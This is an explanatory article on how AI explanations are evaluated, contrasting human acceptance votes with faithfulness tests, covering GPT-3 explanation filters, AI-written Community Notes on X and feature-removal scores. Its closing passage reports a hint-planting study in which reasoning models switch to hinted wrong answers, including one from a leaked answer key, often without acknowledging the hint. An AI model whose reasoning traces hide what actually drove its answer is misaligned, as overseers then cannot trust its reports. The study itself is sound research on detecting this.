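# Judging AI explanations by whether people accept them

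## Why explanation quality has no common measure

Explainable AI is research that tries to give people an understandable account of what an AI system does and why. The account may be highlighted parts of a text, a sentence justifying an answer, or a list of reasons for a refusal. Researchers have no agreed way to tell which explanations are good. One method is to recruit people, called raters, to read an explanation and decide whether it is acceptable. Each yes-or-no verdict is an acceptance judgement, and the share of yes verdicts that an explanation or a system receives is its acceptance rate. Researchers use these judgements to compare systems, to filter out poor explanations before users see them, and to train models.

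### Kinds of explanation

Most explanations from AI systems take one of three forms. One is feature scores, which rate each part of the input by its importance to the output and which software usually displays as highlighting. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of explanations, gives the example of a film review labelled "negative", with the words "extraordinarily horrendous" highlighted. For a long time, feature scores were the usual form in language research. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian et al., 2020) covered 50 papers, 29 of which used feature importance.

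A free-text explanation is ordinary prose and can include facts that the input does not contain. In Wiegreffe and Marasović's example, the statement that a racing dog is running on the track contradicts the claim that the dog is running around its yard. The explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard."

A reasoning trace lays out the steps between a question and its answer. Large language models now write long traces before they answer, while older datasets contain a much shorter form, the chain of supporting facts. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example for a question about the size of the desert around the town of Ghanzi. The first fact is that Ghanzi is in the middle of the Kalahari, and the second is that the Kalahari covers 900,000 square kilometres, which is the answer.

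### The answer and the model

All three forms can explain either the answer or the model, and much confusion in the field comes from mixing these up. An explanation of the answer shows why the answer is correct, whatever process produced it. An explanation of the model shows why the AI system gave the output it gave. The remark about race tracks explains an answer, so it would be just as good if someone had picked the label by tossing a coin.

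An explanation can be good without describing how the model reached its answer. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, explain the answers to commonsense questions. They put the correct answer into the prompt because in pilot studies they had found it hard to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the answer it supported. GPT-3 could write competitive explanations of the correct answer even for questions that it had itself answered wrongly, so those explanations cannot describe how it reached its own answer.

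Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what drove the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to the person reading it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that many researchers claim one while measuring the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was right. Schuff and colleagues also argue that the two properties are independent. If we keep the wording of a plausible and faithful explanation but replace the system behind it with one that works differently, the reader will find the text as convincing as before, but it will no longer describe the system.

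An explanation is sound if its content is true and supports what it is meant to explain. A sound argument for an answer may still be a false account of how the model reached it. The computer scientist Oana-Maria Camburu, in a definition that *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes, warns against confusing faithfulness with a correct argument for solving the task. A rater judging whether to accept an explanation normally sees the input, the output and the explanation, but not the model's workings. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that such human judgement measures plausibility, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

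### One refused loan

An example shows why nobody has produced a universal measure of explanation quality. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under European data protection law, uses a scenario in which a bank's model scores the risk of lending to each applicant, and the bank lends only if the score is below 0.5. Suppose one applicant scores 0.62, mainly because of many credit inquiries on her accounts, a reason that also appears in the loan example of *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021). Three people want an explanation: the applicant, an auditor who checks that the bank obeys the law, and a developer who maintains the model.

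The first problem is that there is nothing to compare the explanation with. The bank can check predictions, at least for the people it lends to, by seeing whether they repay. But there is no record of the true reasons for the 0.62. The applicant knows only what the bank tells them. The developer can inspect every parameter of the model, but needs an explanation method to turn parameters into reasons, and the quality of that method is in doubt. The auditor could compare the explanation with the reasons that loan officers wrote down in past years, but these show what an officer would have said about such an application. An explanation could match them word for word and still misdescribe the model.

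*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) attributes the field's many disorganized metrics to the lack of a known correct explanation to check against. It compares this to judging how well a program has sorted data into groups when nobody knows the right grouping. To address the problem, it constructs artificial data for which the correct explanation is known by design. This is a real gain for testing explanation methods, but it does not provide the correct explanation for a model that a bank has trained on its own customers' data.

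For explanations of the answer, researchers often use human-written explanations as a reference. These can be very poor. For example, CoS-E, a widely used dataset, includes a question about what results from applying for a job. The answer is "being employed", and the human explanation amounts to "being employed applying for job". When Wiegreffe and colleagues had raters compare pairs of explanations, the raters preferred GPT-3's to CoS-E's in 44.8 per cent of cases and CoS-E's in 20.3 per cent, with the rest tied. A score based on closeness to CoS-E would often have been higher for the worse explanation.

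Better references are of limited help because two good explanations can use quite different words. Schuff and colleagues collect the evidence on how well automatic scores track people's ratings. Most of these scores count overlap with a human reference. In a study of explanations for questions about images, the best of ten scores reached a rank correlation of 0.29 with human ratings, where 1 would mean the same ordering. In a study of explanations of probabilistic models, the best of eleven reached 0.39, while human ratings of clarity and informativeness correlated with each other at 0.82. In their own experiment, 75 raters assessed the output of ten question-answering systems and five artificial comparison systems, and most of the correlations between scores and ratings were below 0.5. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, finds few metrics designed for natural-language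 explanations, and few metrics of any kind with a threshold for "good".

Even if the bank had a perfect record of why the model produced 0.62, the three readers would want different things from it. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) says that a refused applicant wants the main reasons and a way to reverse the decision, a regulator wants to understand the behaviour of the whole system, and a developer wants to know where the model is more or less confident. An explanation such as "too many credit inquiries; make no new ones for a while and apply again" may serve the applicant well. But it gives the regulator almost no useful information, because unlawful discrimination shows up across thousands of decisions and rarely in one, and it gives the developer no information about whether to trust the model on people with short credit histories.

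The same explanation can be much more useful to some readers than to others. *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) gives the example of telling an applicant that her credit score resembled another customer's, which might help an engineer but has little to no value for her. Yet Arya and colleagues recommend comparing the applicant with similar customers when the explanation is for a loan officer who wants to check the model's recommendation. In *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2020) say that judging an explanation's quality has more to do with the person who receives it than with the system that produces it.

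Explanations also serve different purposes, which makes a common measure of quality harder to find. *An operational framework for guiding human evaluation in Explainable and Trustworthy AI* (Confalonieri and Alonso-Moral, 2023) uses a list of nine goals for explanations, including persuading users to act, helping them decide well and helping them find defects. A bank that wants fewer complaints and an auditor who wants to find defects could correctly give the same explanation opposite grades.

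Schuff and colleagues infer that no definition of a good explanation can be universal, but they do not conclude that quality is a matter of taste. Readers in a similar position respond in similar ways, so a researcher can measure quality objectively within a suitable group. A bank that measures how often refused applicants accept its explanations may learn something reliable about those applicants, but nothing about auditors. *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* is more ambitious and proposes a single estimate of how explainable a system is. Researchers might use that estimate to rank two systems by how much they explain, but not to determine whether an applicant got the information she needed.

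Even for one reader with one purpose, the properties that make an explanation good conflict with each other. Researchers want a highlight to be compact, sufficient (the highlighted words alone would lead to the same label) and comprehensive (it leaves out none of the supporting evidence). In the film review, "extraordinarily horrendous" is compact and sufficient, but a comprehensive highlight must also include the reviewer's refusal to "waste any more words", which makes it less compact.

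Confalonieri and Alonso-Moral measured how the length of an explanation affects accuracy and speed. Thirteen people, mostly master's students, classified wines using a decision tree, a chart of successive tests that ends in a category. Some questions came with a three-layer tree and others with a five-layer tree. People classified more accurately with the larger tree, but their median time per question rose from about 20 seconds to about 31. The researchers judged the longer explanation preferable. With thirteen participants the result is only suggestive, and the judgment also depends on how much the extra time matters to the user, who might be a loan officer with customers waiting.

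In the loan case, the applicant needs a short list of variables, because a complete account of how dozens of them combined to give 0.62 would make it hard to find the one thing she can change. A short list is risky for the auditor, since it may omit a variable that stands in for ethnicity or sex. The developer wants every detail, including details that the bank has reasons not to circulate. *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021), a study based on interviews with banks and their supervisors, describes an AI system whose main users, the bank's own middle-office staff, got no detailed view of its workings, so that they could not game it.

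Schuff and colleagues object that adding up the scores for each property hides which properties improved and which got worse. The total also depends on how much weight each property gets. Those weights have to reflect somebody's needs, and the applicant, the auditor and the developer would each set them differently.

### Three levels of evaluation

Without a universal measure, researchers have to choose what kind of evidence to collect. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorted the options into three levels that researchers still use.

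Doshi-Velez and Kim call the level closest to practice application-grounded evaluation. People do a real task using the explanations, and the researcher measures how well they do it. For example, doctors diagnose patients, or a lawyer in the loan case searches the bank's decisions for discrimination. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such studies to compare the results with a demanding baseline: how much explanations written by people would help with the same task. This kind of evaluation gives the strongest evidence because it tests what the system is for, but it is slow and expensive, and experts are hard to recruit.

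Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. For example, they read an application and the reasons, then predict whether the model refused it. In counterfactual simulation, they say what would have to change for the output to be different. In a forced choice, they see two explanations and pick the better one.

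Functionally grounded evaluation involves no human participants. Researchers compute a proxy for explanation quality, such as the number of factors in an explanation, on the theory that fewer factors are easier to grasp. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this approach most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model or property in question. Schuff and colleagues know of no established evidence that the usual scores for language explanations reflect how valuable the explanations are to users. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) finds that researchers still underuse human evaluation and that explanation methods favour the developer's point of view too heavily.

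An acceptance judgement belongs at the human-grounded level. Doshi-Velez and Kim's nearest example is the forced choice, which they describe as a quantified version of a basic test of face validity (does it look right to people?). The task that Confalonieri and Alonso-Moral call verification is closer. In it, a participant sees an input, an output and an explanation and rates his or her satisfaction. An acceptance judgement is the same task with only two ratings, accept and reject. In forward simulation, by contrast, a participant predicts the model's output, and the prediction can be checked against the actual output. The procedure for an acceptance judgement has no such check, because the rater's acceptance is itself the result.

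Asking real users whether they accept an explanation does not change the level of the evaluation. If refused applicants at a real bank accept their explanations, the bank learns that they are satisfied, but not whether they went on to do anything better. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a model on raters' verdicts and used it to pick out acceptable explanations from GPT-3's output. A researcher who relies on such a model's predictions instead of new verdicts drops back to the functional level, using a proxy for judgements that were already a proxy.

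### What practitioners say

Nine people who evaluate AI output for a living also stressed that there is no single definition of a good explanation. Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026), in *ExCritique*, interviewed them for 30 to 45 minutes each before designing a tool for inspecting explanations. The participants were five research scientists at large technology companies, two PhD students and two professors. One said that goodness depends on the task. Five named factualness as a useful objective measure, and participants also mentioned relevance, logical consistency, clarity and context.

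All nine participants said that automated judges and metrics were becoming a popular choice. In industry they are almost always the default for open-ended text, because work moves fast and human annotation is often infeasible. The academics were more willing to collect human verdicts. One professor collects them for a small subset and compares them with the automated scores on the rest. But the participants found the scores hard to interpret and fell back on their own reading. "If the score is aligned with my judgment, then I trust it," said one practitioner, who was thus using human judgment to check a score meant to replace it. Nine interviews cannot show how common these habits are, and three of the nine participants had never evaluated explanations directly and spoke from work on translations or summaries.

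There are three competing views on how to judge explanations without a common measure. One is that explanations exist for people, so whether people accept them is the most practical evidence of their quality. Another is that an explanation of a model has to pass tests against how the model actually works, however convincing it sounds. The third is that an explanation's worth is its decision value, meaning how much it improves the decisions of the people who receive it.

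## The case for asking people to accept or reject

If a class has not followed a teacher's proof, the teacher has not yet explained it to them, even if every line is correct. On this view, an explanation succeeds when the person it is for accepts it, so that person's verdict is direct evidence of success. A word-overlap score is evidence only if someone has shown that it correlates with such verdicts. Wiegreffe and colleagues cite psychologists who hold that explanations are good only to the extent that people find them satisfying.

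The view is most convincing for explanations of the answer, which a rater can judge without knowing anything about the model.

Asking people for a verdict also requires no reference text. Danilevsky and colleagues count this as an advantage, because evaluators don't have to assume there is only one good explanation or measure how close another text comes to it. But it was the least common formal method in their survey of 50 papers. Of these, 32 had no standard evaluation or only an informal one, 12 compared explanations with a reference, and 9 asked people, including one that relied on a single judge. Some papers did more than one of these.

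Researchers also don't have to agree on a list of criteria or how to weight them, because the rater considers truth, relevance and length together and gives one answer. If the raters come from the explanation's intended audience, their answers reflect how much that audience values each criterion.

Judging explanations is also cheaper than writing them. Most datasets of explanations contain text that researchers paid crowdworkers to write, and even careful projects often ended up with bad grammar or bad logic. Wiegreffe and colleagues instead paid crowdworkers $0.20 to judge a page of five explanations, which took 35 to 39 seconds. That is about 4 cents and less than eight seconds per verdict. The roughly 19,000 verdicts they collected for each of their two tasks therefore cost about $750, before fees and entrance tests. Verdicts are also easier to check than prose, because researchers can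 combine several people's verdicts on the same explanation and compare them to spot careless raters.

The cost argument is weaker now that language models can both write and judge explanations. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) estimates that three human verdicts on whether a rationale is well grounded cost about $0.60, assuming a minute each at $12 an hour, and that a model's verdict costs about $0.017. The human majority accepted 238 of the 247 rationales the model accepted. The model also rejected 33 that the majority accepted, about 12 per cent of the majority's acceptances. So a researcher who only wants cheap verdicts may no longer need people for most of them. But the study had to compare the model's verdicts with human votes to find out how far to trust the model, and those votes remain the standard.

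### Five explanations, three votes, one filter

Wiegreffe and colleagues turned the argument into a working procedure that some current systems still resemble. They used two tasks. CommonsenseQA consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. SNLI is a language inference task, in which the system decides whether the first sentence of a pair makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it open. One CommonsenseQA question asks where you would find an auditorium with only one person speaking. The options are a theatre, a park, a university campus, a crowd and lights, and the correct answer is the campus.

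GPT-3 first writes five explanations. Its prompt contains between 8 and 24 solved examples with explanations, followed by the new question and its correct answer. GPT-3 produces the default explanation by taking the most probable next word at every step. It produces the other four by picking words partly at random, which makes them more varied and more erratic. The examples in the prompt made a large difference. When raters compared explanations modelled on 115 that the researchers had written by hand with explanations modelled on CoS-E's, they preferred the first kind in 79.6 per cent of comparisons and the second in only 6.9 per cent. So the method greatly reduces the writing, but someone still has to write a few explanations well.

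Three raters then look at the question, the correct answer and the five candidates, and each ticks every candidate that adequately explains the answer. The instructions are to treat the answer as correct even if they disagree with it, overlook small grammatical mistakes, and accept an explanation if part of it is sufficient, even if the rest is nonsense. Because this standard is low, a rejection is more informative than an acceptance.

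Finally, the researchers use the votes to train a smaller language model, T0-3B, as a filter. It learns to predict whether raters would accept an explanation, given the question and answer. From five new candidates, it picks the one it predicts raters are most likely to accept. For the auditorium question, the candidate to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability described an auditorium as a large room for lectures and added that one person speaking probably means a lecture. This is true, but it leaves out the campus. The filter picked a candidate saying that universities often use their auditoriums for lectures and other events where one person might speak. All three raters had accepted the filter's choice, and at least one had rejected the other candidate.

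Wiegreffe and colleagues counted an explanation as acceptable only if all three raters accepted it, a strict rule that makes pass rates depend on how well raters agree. GPT-3's default explanation passed for 46.3 per cent of CommonsenseQA items and 31.5 per cent of language-inference items. Its randomly varied explanations passed less often individually, at 25.1 and 11.3 per cent. But at least one of the five candidates passed for 79.5 per cent of CommonsenseQA items and 51.2 per cent of language-inference items. GPT-3 could often write an acceptable explanation, and the difficulty was picking it out from the others.

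The filter partly succeeded in finding it. The table gives Wiegreffe and colleagues' figures for the percentage of test items where each method of choosing one candidate picked an explanation that all three raters had accepted.

| Way of choosing one of the five | CommonsenseQA | Language inference |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.6 | 14.7 |
| Filter that sees only the explanation | 47.3 | 30.9 |
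| Highest probability according to GPT-3 | 52.0 | 32.0 |
| Filter that also sees the question and answer | 59.9 | 38.7 |
| Perfect choice (the ceiling) | 82.0 | 52.4 |

The ceilings here, which a perfect choice would reach, are slightly higher than the 79.5 and 51.2 per cent in the paper's earlier count. The filter closed about a quarter of the gap between GPT-3's own probabilities and the ceiling on CommonsenseQA, and about a third on language inference. It did better at ranking all the explanations. On average precision, which reaches 100 when every accepted explanation ranks above every rejected one, the filter scored 64.0 on CommonsenseQA, compared with 45.6 for GPT-3's probabilities.

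Raters also compared the filter's choices with explanations that people had written. The strongest human competitor for CommonsenseQA was ECQA, a dataset built to fix the faults of CoS-E. The filter raised the share of comparisons in which raters preferred GPT-3's explanation from 45.7 to 70.1 per cent, and lowered ECQA's share from 44.5 to 19.9 per cent. This comparison is a little unfair to ECQA because its explanations also cover why the other options are wrong, and the raters never saw those options. On language inference the filter brought no clear gain, and raters still preferred the human explanations, by 49.9 to 43.2 per cent.

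The acceptance rates are out of date, since the researchers used a version of GPT-3 from the summer of 2021 and current models write far better. The useful finding is that about 5,000 yes-or-no votes, one per explanation, were enough to train a filter nearly as good as the one trained on three votes per explanation.

### What the votes reward

If raters apply their own criteria, researchers will want to know what those criteria are. Wiegreffe and colleagues had raters score explanations on separate qualities and calculated how closely each quality correlated with acceptance. The rank correlation was 0.31 for grammar, 0.25 for generality (whether a reader can judge if the statement is true without seeing the question) and 0.22 for supporting the answer. It was 0.17 for factual truth, 0.16 for having enough information and only 0.05 for containing new information.

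At first glance, these figures suggest that raters reward explanations that read well and hardly care whether they learn anything. For example, GPT-3's explanation for the job question was that applying can lead to being employed, which is a good outcome. It adds almost nothing to the question and answer, but all three raters preferred it to CoS-E's garbled version.

That reading needs caution for two reasons. First, the correlations pool GPT-3's explanations with those from three human-written datasets, including CoS-E. Most of CoS-E's explanations were ungrammatical and raters rejected nearly all of them, while GPT-3's were almost always grammatical, so some of the link between grammar and acceptance may come from CoS-E alone. Second, raters seldom agreed on whether an explanation contained new information, so that score was mostly noise and could not correlate strongly with acceptance.

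The filter trained on the votes provides better evidence, because all the candidates it chose among came from GPT-3. On 156 CommonsenseQA items, it picked something other than the default explanation. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average score for new information rose from 0.1 for the default explanations to 0.7 for the filter's choices, and the score for supporting the answer rose from 0.5 to 0.9. Grammar fell from 1.0 to 0.8. On language inference, new information and support also rose, and grammar also fell. So once nearly every candidate is grammatical, raters seem to favour content. But the score for factual truth on CommonsenseQA fell from 0.8 to 0.7, so the filter selected explanations that raters liked more at the expense of a little accuracy.

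*ACORN* (2024), a dataset of human ratings for commonsense explanations, also suggests that content matters to people. In a statistical model that predicted the overall rating from the separate qualities, new information accounted for 58 per cent of the predictive power, factual accuracy for 20 per cent and good writing for 7 per cent. Raters scored explanations from 1 to 5 instead of accepting or rejecting them, and a share of predictive power is not a correlation, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Still, *ACORN* strongly suggests that people generally care whether an explanation teaches them something.

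In the table above, a filter that was not given the question or the answer still chose an accepted explanation for 47.3 per cent of CommonsenseQA items, against 30.6 per cent for a random choice. That gain is more than half of the full filter's improvement over chance. This filter could not check whether an explanation fit the question, so a good part of acceptance depends on how an explanation reads on its own. The rest of the full filter's improvement shows that raters also respond to fit.

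Individual votes can be odd. In another item, a man removes a shelf to make room for his tall hardcovers, and the answer is that the shelf came from a bookcase. The filter chose an explanation that tall books take up vertical space, so an upper shelf must be removed. At least one rater rejected it. All three raters accepted another candidate, which never mentions a shelf and seems to describe removing the bookcases themselves. The filter arguably made the better choice, but it was counted as a failure. The researchers picked this item at random from the filter's failures.

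### Seven new raters

The filter may have learned the preferences of just a few people. Only 14 raters supplied the training votes for language inference, and Wiegreffe and colleagues call acceptability subjective. To check this, they had seven people who weren't involved in the earlier work vote again on the language-inference test items.

The filter's success rate fell from 38.7 to 35.0 per cent, but the new raters were stricter, and the ceiling also fell, from 52.4 to 46.4 per cent. With either group of raters, the filter found an acceptable explanation in about three quarters of the cases that had one. Its average precision rose slightly, from 47.6 to 49.5. Its lead over GPT-3's own probabilities in choosing a single explanation shrank from 6.7 points to 3.4, which is the one disappointing result.

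This result is good evidence that votes are not just private whims, because a filter trained on one group's votes would otherwise have been little help in predicting another's. But the two groups were fairly similar. The new raters came from the same crowdsourcing platform, had to live in one of five English-speaking countries, and had to pass an exam that the researchers marked against their own answers. The median score in the exam's first run was 11 out of 18, and 11 became the pass mark. An exam like this removes people who misunderstand the task, but it also removes people who understand it and see explanations differently from the researchers.

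So the test shows that the filter learned a standard that many people of one kind share. Wiegreffe and colleagues warn that acceptability may vary significantly between populations. They repeated the votes only for language inference, where the answer depends mostly on the two sentences, and not for commonsense questions, where differences in background can matter more. A company could reasonably rely on such a filter if its users resemble the raters, but a bank could not assume that it works for refused applicants until some of them had voted.

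### From one explanation to a whole system

If votes can be used to separate good explanations from bad ones, they may also help us evaluate the system that wrote them. In *Explanation as Evaluation*, Groth, Cochez and colleagues (2026) propose defining a system's performance as the combined quality of the explanations it gives for its outputs.

Groth and colleagues are concerned with fields where nobody can mark the outputs right or wrong. If the law changed last month, old cases are a poor test of a system that predicts whether a legal appeal will succeed. A system that helps with research works on questions nobody can answer yet. People already cope with this problem when they judge each other's work. Reviewers of a scientific paper cannot look up the true result, so they examine the evidence and the reasoning. Groth and colleagues want to judge AI systems in the same way, by choosing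 the qualities that matter for the task, having the system explain its outputs, and assessing the explanations continuously while the system is in use.

They define acceptability as whether the intended recipient can agree with or approve of the argument. It is one of about twenty qualities on their list, alongside soundness, clarity and fairness, so a human verdict would be only part of the assessment. Their demonstration used no human verdicts. Language models wrote explanations of why an experimental dementia drug worked better than the standard one, some sound but unclear and others persuasive but unsound, and two other language models graded them. Both gave one unsound explanation 1 out of 5 for soundness. When the researchers asked the graders to answer as lay users, one of them, Anthropic's Claude, raised its soundness score to 3 and its persuasiveness score from 1 to 4, citing the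 lay reader's lack of medical knowledge. A model playing a lay reader is weak evidence of how real ones would respond, but if real patients responded the same way, their acceptance would be a poor guide to a medical system's performance.

More importantly, Groth and colleagues did not compare explanation quality with how often a system is right. GPT-3 could explain correct answers it had not chosen, which gives some reason to doubt that one indicates the other.

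The idea has better support where a reader can check the reasons immediately. For *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel and colleagues, 2024), annotators labelled language-inference items, wrote a reason for each label, and then judged whether the reasons made sense for the labels. On one item about the price of newspaper inserts, annotators gave reasons for all three labels. One reason was based on a price of 5 dollars, while another cited the 5 or 6 cents given in the text. The reasons show that somebody misread the text, whereas the labels alone would look like an honest difference of opinion.

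When the researchers kept only the labels whose reasons the other annotators had accepted, agreement between pairs of annotators rose from 0.31–0.42 to 0.64–0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Part of that rise is automatic, because removing the labels that other annotators reject makes the remaining ones agree more, whether or not the rejected labels were wrong. But rejecting a reason can clearly expose a bad answer, at least when the evidence is a sentence or two that the rater has just read. *EVADE* (2025) uses language models both to write such reasons and to judge them.

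### Votes on a live platform

The social network X uses people's ratings to decide which AI-written explanations to show the public. A Community Note is a short text under a post that explains why the post is misleading, so it is an explanation of the answer in the sense used here. Volunteers rate each proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X shows it widely only if people who normally disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems have been able to propose notes too, but volunteers still decide which ones appear.

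Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the largest of these systems, the Community Writer. They work for the company that runs X and built the system themselves. Its design is similar to the 2021 design. Two language models draft up to three notes each for a post, and a model trained on past ratings picks the best draft from each. Other models, including one trained to predict whether volunteers will find a note helpful, then reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. The remaining drafts go to the volunteers.

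Over four weeks in June 2026, the system drafted notes for 76,787 posts in the largest stream and submitted notes for 8,981 of them. The filters therefore spared volunteers almost nine tenths of the drafts, but volunteers found a note helpful for only 946 of the remaining posts, about one in ten. Across the platform, the Community Writer produced 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those that volunteers found helpful, while using 22 per cent of the ratings. It used so few ratings partly because another model uses early votes to identify and delete notes that are likely to fail.

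A note can fail to reach helpful status even if nobody dislikes it, because it needs about ten ratings to qualify, and 54 per cent of the undecided notes had fewer. A low acceptance rate on a volunteer platform may therefore only mean that few people rated the notes, whereas in a paid study every explanation gets three votes.

X also uses acceptance to measure the whole system, much as Groth and colleagues suggest. An AI writer's score is the number of its notes that volunteers found helpful minus the number they found unhelpful, divided by its total number of notes, leaving out those that too few people rated. A writer that scores 10 per cent may submit 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20 per cent may submit 500. No expert has to decide in advance what a good note is, and a system whose notes volunteers dislike soon reaches few readers.

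Outside researchers have found that AI writers do well by this standard. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) compared AI-written and human-written notes from February to May 2026. Volunteers gave the helpful status to 14.1 per cent of the AI-written notes and 9.0 per cent of the human-written ones. Some of the difference may come from the posts each group wrote about, because AI writers work from lists of posts on which users have asked for a note or questioned the content, while people can write about any post.

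There is also some evidence that the voting can go together with accuracy. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, which found 97 per cent of them entirely accurate. Those notes date from before AI systems could take part, so the study doesn't show that this still holds when the writer is an AI system built to win votes. One of the Community Writer's two drafting models has already been trained on what volunteers found helpful, much as *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) had proposed.

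X has also tried asking volunteers to do more than rate notes. In its Collaborative Notes, a language model writes a draft, which volunteers rate and can suggest changes to, and the model may then revise it. De and colleagues found that the revisions made the notes more helpful, but that only 1.8 per cent of these notes reached the helpful status. The median number of raters was five, compared with 12 for other AI-written notes and 23 for human-written ones. De and colleagues suspect that some volunteers dislike working on AI drafts and that others are put off by being expected to write something. If they are right about the second group, the old argument that judging is easier than writing holds for volunteers as well as for paid raters.

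The volunteers who took part were unusually committed, having cast an average of 936 ratings, compared with 252 for people who rated other notes. Their political leanings were also further apart, and most had already earned the right to write notes. X's readers did not choose these volunteers to speak for them, and a note that satisfies the volunteers may still explain nothing to someone who opens the app once a week.

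## The case for testing explanations against the model

An explanation of the model is a claim about a mechanism, like a mechanic's claim that a noise comes from a worn wheel bearing. The driver may find the mechanic's claim convincing, but somebody has to take the wheel off to find out whether it is true. People who want to test explanations against the model think raters are in the driver's position.

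Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to keep human opinions of an explanation out of any test of its faithfulness. They also exclude human-written reference explanations, because we need explanations of the model's mistakes too. If the bank's model treated a missing income as an income of zero, no loan officer would have written that down as a reason.

They also exclude the performance of people who use the explanations. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find highlighted words more convincing than highlighted punctuation, so they trust the right answers more than the wrong ones. This improves their performance on the task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with what the model relied on.

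Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that she takes to be the model's reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. An obviously bad explanation would at least make the judge cautious, but a convincing one could lead her to rely on a prediction she would have ignored had she known its real basis.

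### Removing the features that matter

The most direct test applies to feature scores. If an explanation lists the features that mattered, changing those features should change the output, and changing the others should leave it about the same. Researchers usually delete the highlighted words when the input is text, and they can replace the applicant's values when it is a loan application.

In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) turn this into a score. In an example with invented figures, the explanation for the applicant whose risk score was 0.62 lists only her credit inquiries. The researcher changes the number of inquiries three times, keeping everything else the same, and gets risk scores of 0.26, 0.30 and 0.34, an average change, n, of 0.32. The researcher then restores the original number of inquiries and varies all the other features, which gives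 risk scores of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.66, an average change, s, of 0.03.

Necessity is 1 − exp(−n), or 0.274, and it rises as the listed features make more difference. Sufficiency is exp(−s), or 0.970, and it falls if the unlisted features make a difference. The faithfulness score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.274 × 0.970 / (0.274 + 0.970), or about 0.43. A harmonic mean stays low if either value is low. The table compares this explanation with two others for the same applicant.

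| Features listed | Change when the listed features vary | Change when the others vary | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit inquiries | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| Income | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Every feature | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.45 |

A rater might well find low income a more natural reason for a refusal than credit inquiries, but the explanation that lists low income scores only 0.07, while the one that lists credit inquiries scores 0.43. A probability cannot change by more than 1, so necessity cannot exceed 0.63 and the whole score cannot exceed about 0.77, which makes 0.43 better than it looks. Researchers can use the score to compare explanations, but it is not a grade out of 1.

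As the last row of the table shows, an explanation that lists every feature gets the best score because it leaves out nothing that could matter, although it would be of little use to the applicant. Stradiotti and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting how many features an explanation can list.

Another weakness, according to Jacovi and Goldberg, is that removal tests assume each feature contributes independently. Suppose the applicant's many inquiries and her recently opened accounts would each be enough for the model to refuse her. Changing the inquiries alone might then leave her risk score at 0.62, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the inquiries didn't matter.

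Stradiotti and colleagues also measure stability by running a method ten times and calculating how closely the resulting feature scores correlate. Many explanation methods involve random sampling, so they can give different reasons for the same refusal on different runs. A bank could then rerun the method until it got a reason it liked. Low stability is therefore a warning sign, but a stable method can still give the same wrong reason every time.

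### Planting a hint

A reasoning trace does not score the features of the input, and it may omit the real cause of the answer. Researchers therefore introduce a possible cause themselves. They record the model's answer to a question, then ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful trace should include the hint as a reason for the answer.

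Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are publicly available. The 498 multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, a broad academic test, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Young used six hints, which all pointed to the same wrong option for a given question:

- a Stanford professor believes this is the answer;
- the model chose this option in a previous conversation;
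- metadata attached to the question gives this as the answer;
- the automated grader expects this answer;
- someone found this answer by getting into the answer key without permission;
- the option simply appears first in the list.

The five text hints led models to switch to the suggested option 10,276 times, in about a third of the runs with such hints. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, read each of these traces and judged that 69.7 per cent acknowledged the hint as a basis for the answer. Rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The size of the model made little difference, but the kind of hint mattered much more. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79.4 per cent of cases, the professor in 53.9 per cent and the previous conversation in only 35.5 per cent.

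Some models may have switched by chance. When Young only moved the wrong option to first place, models switched to it in 186 of 5,976 runs, so chance probably explains few of the switches overall. Chance may explain more of the low figure for the previous-conversation hint, which produced only 650 switches.

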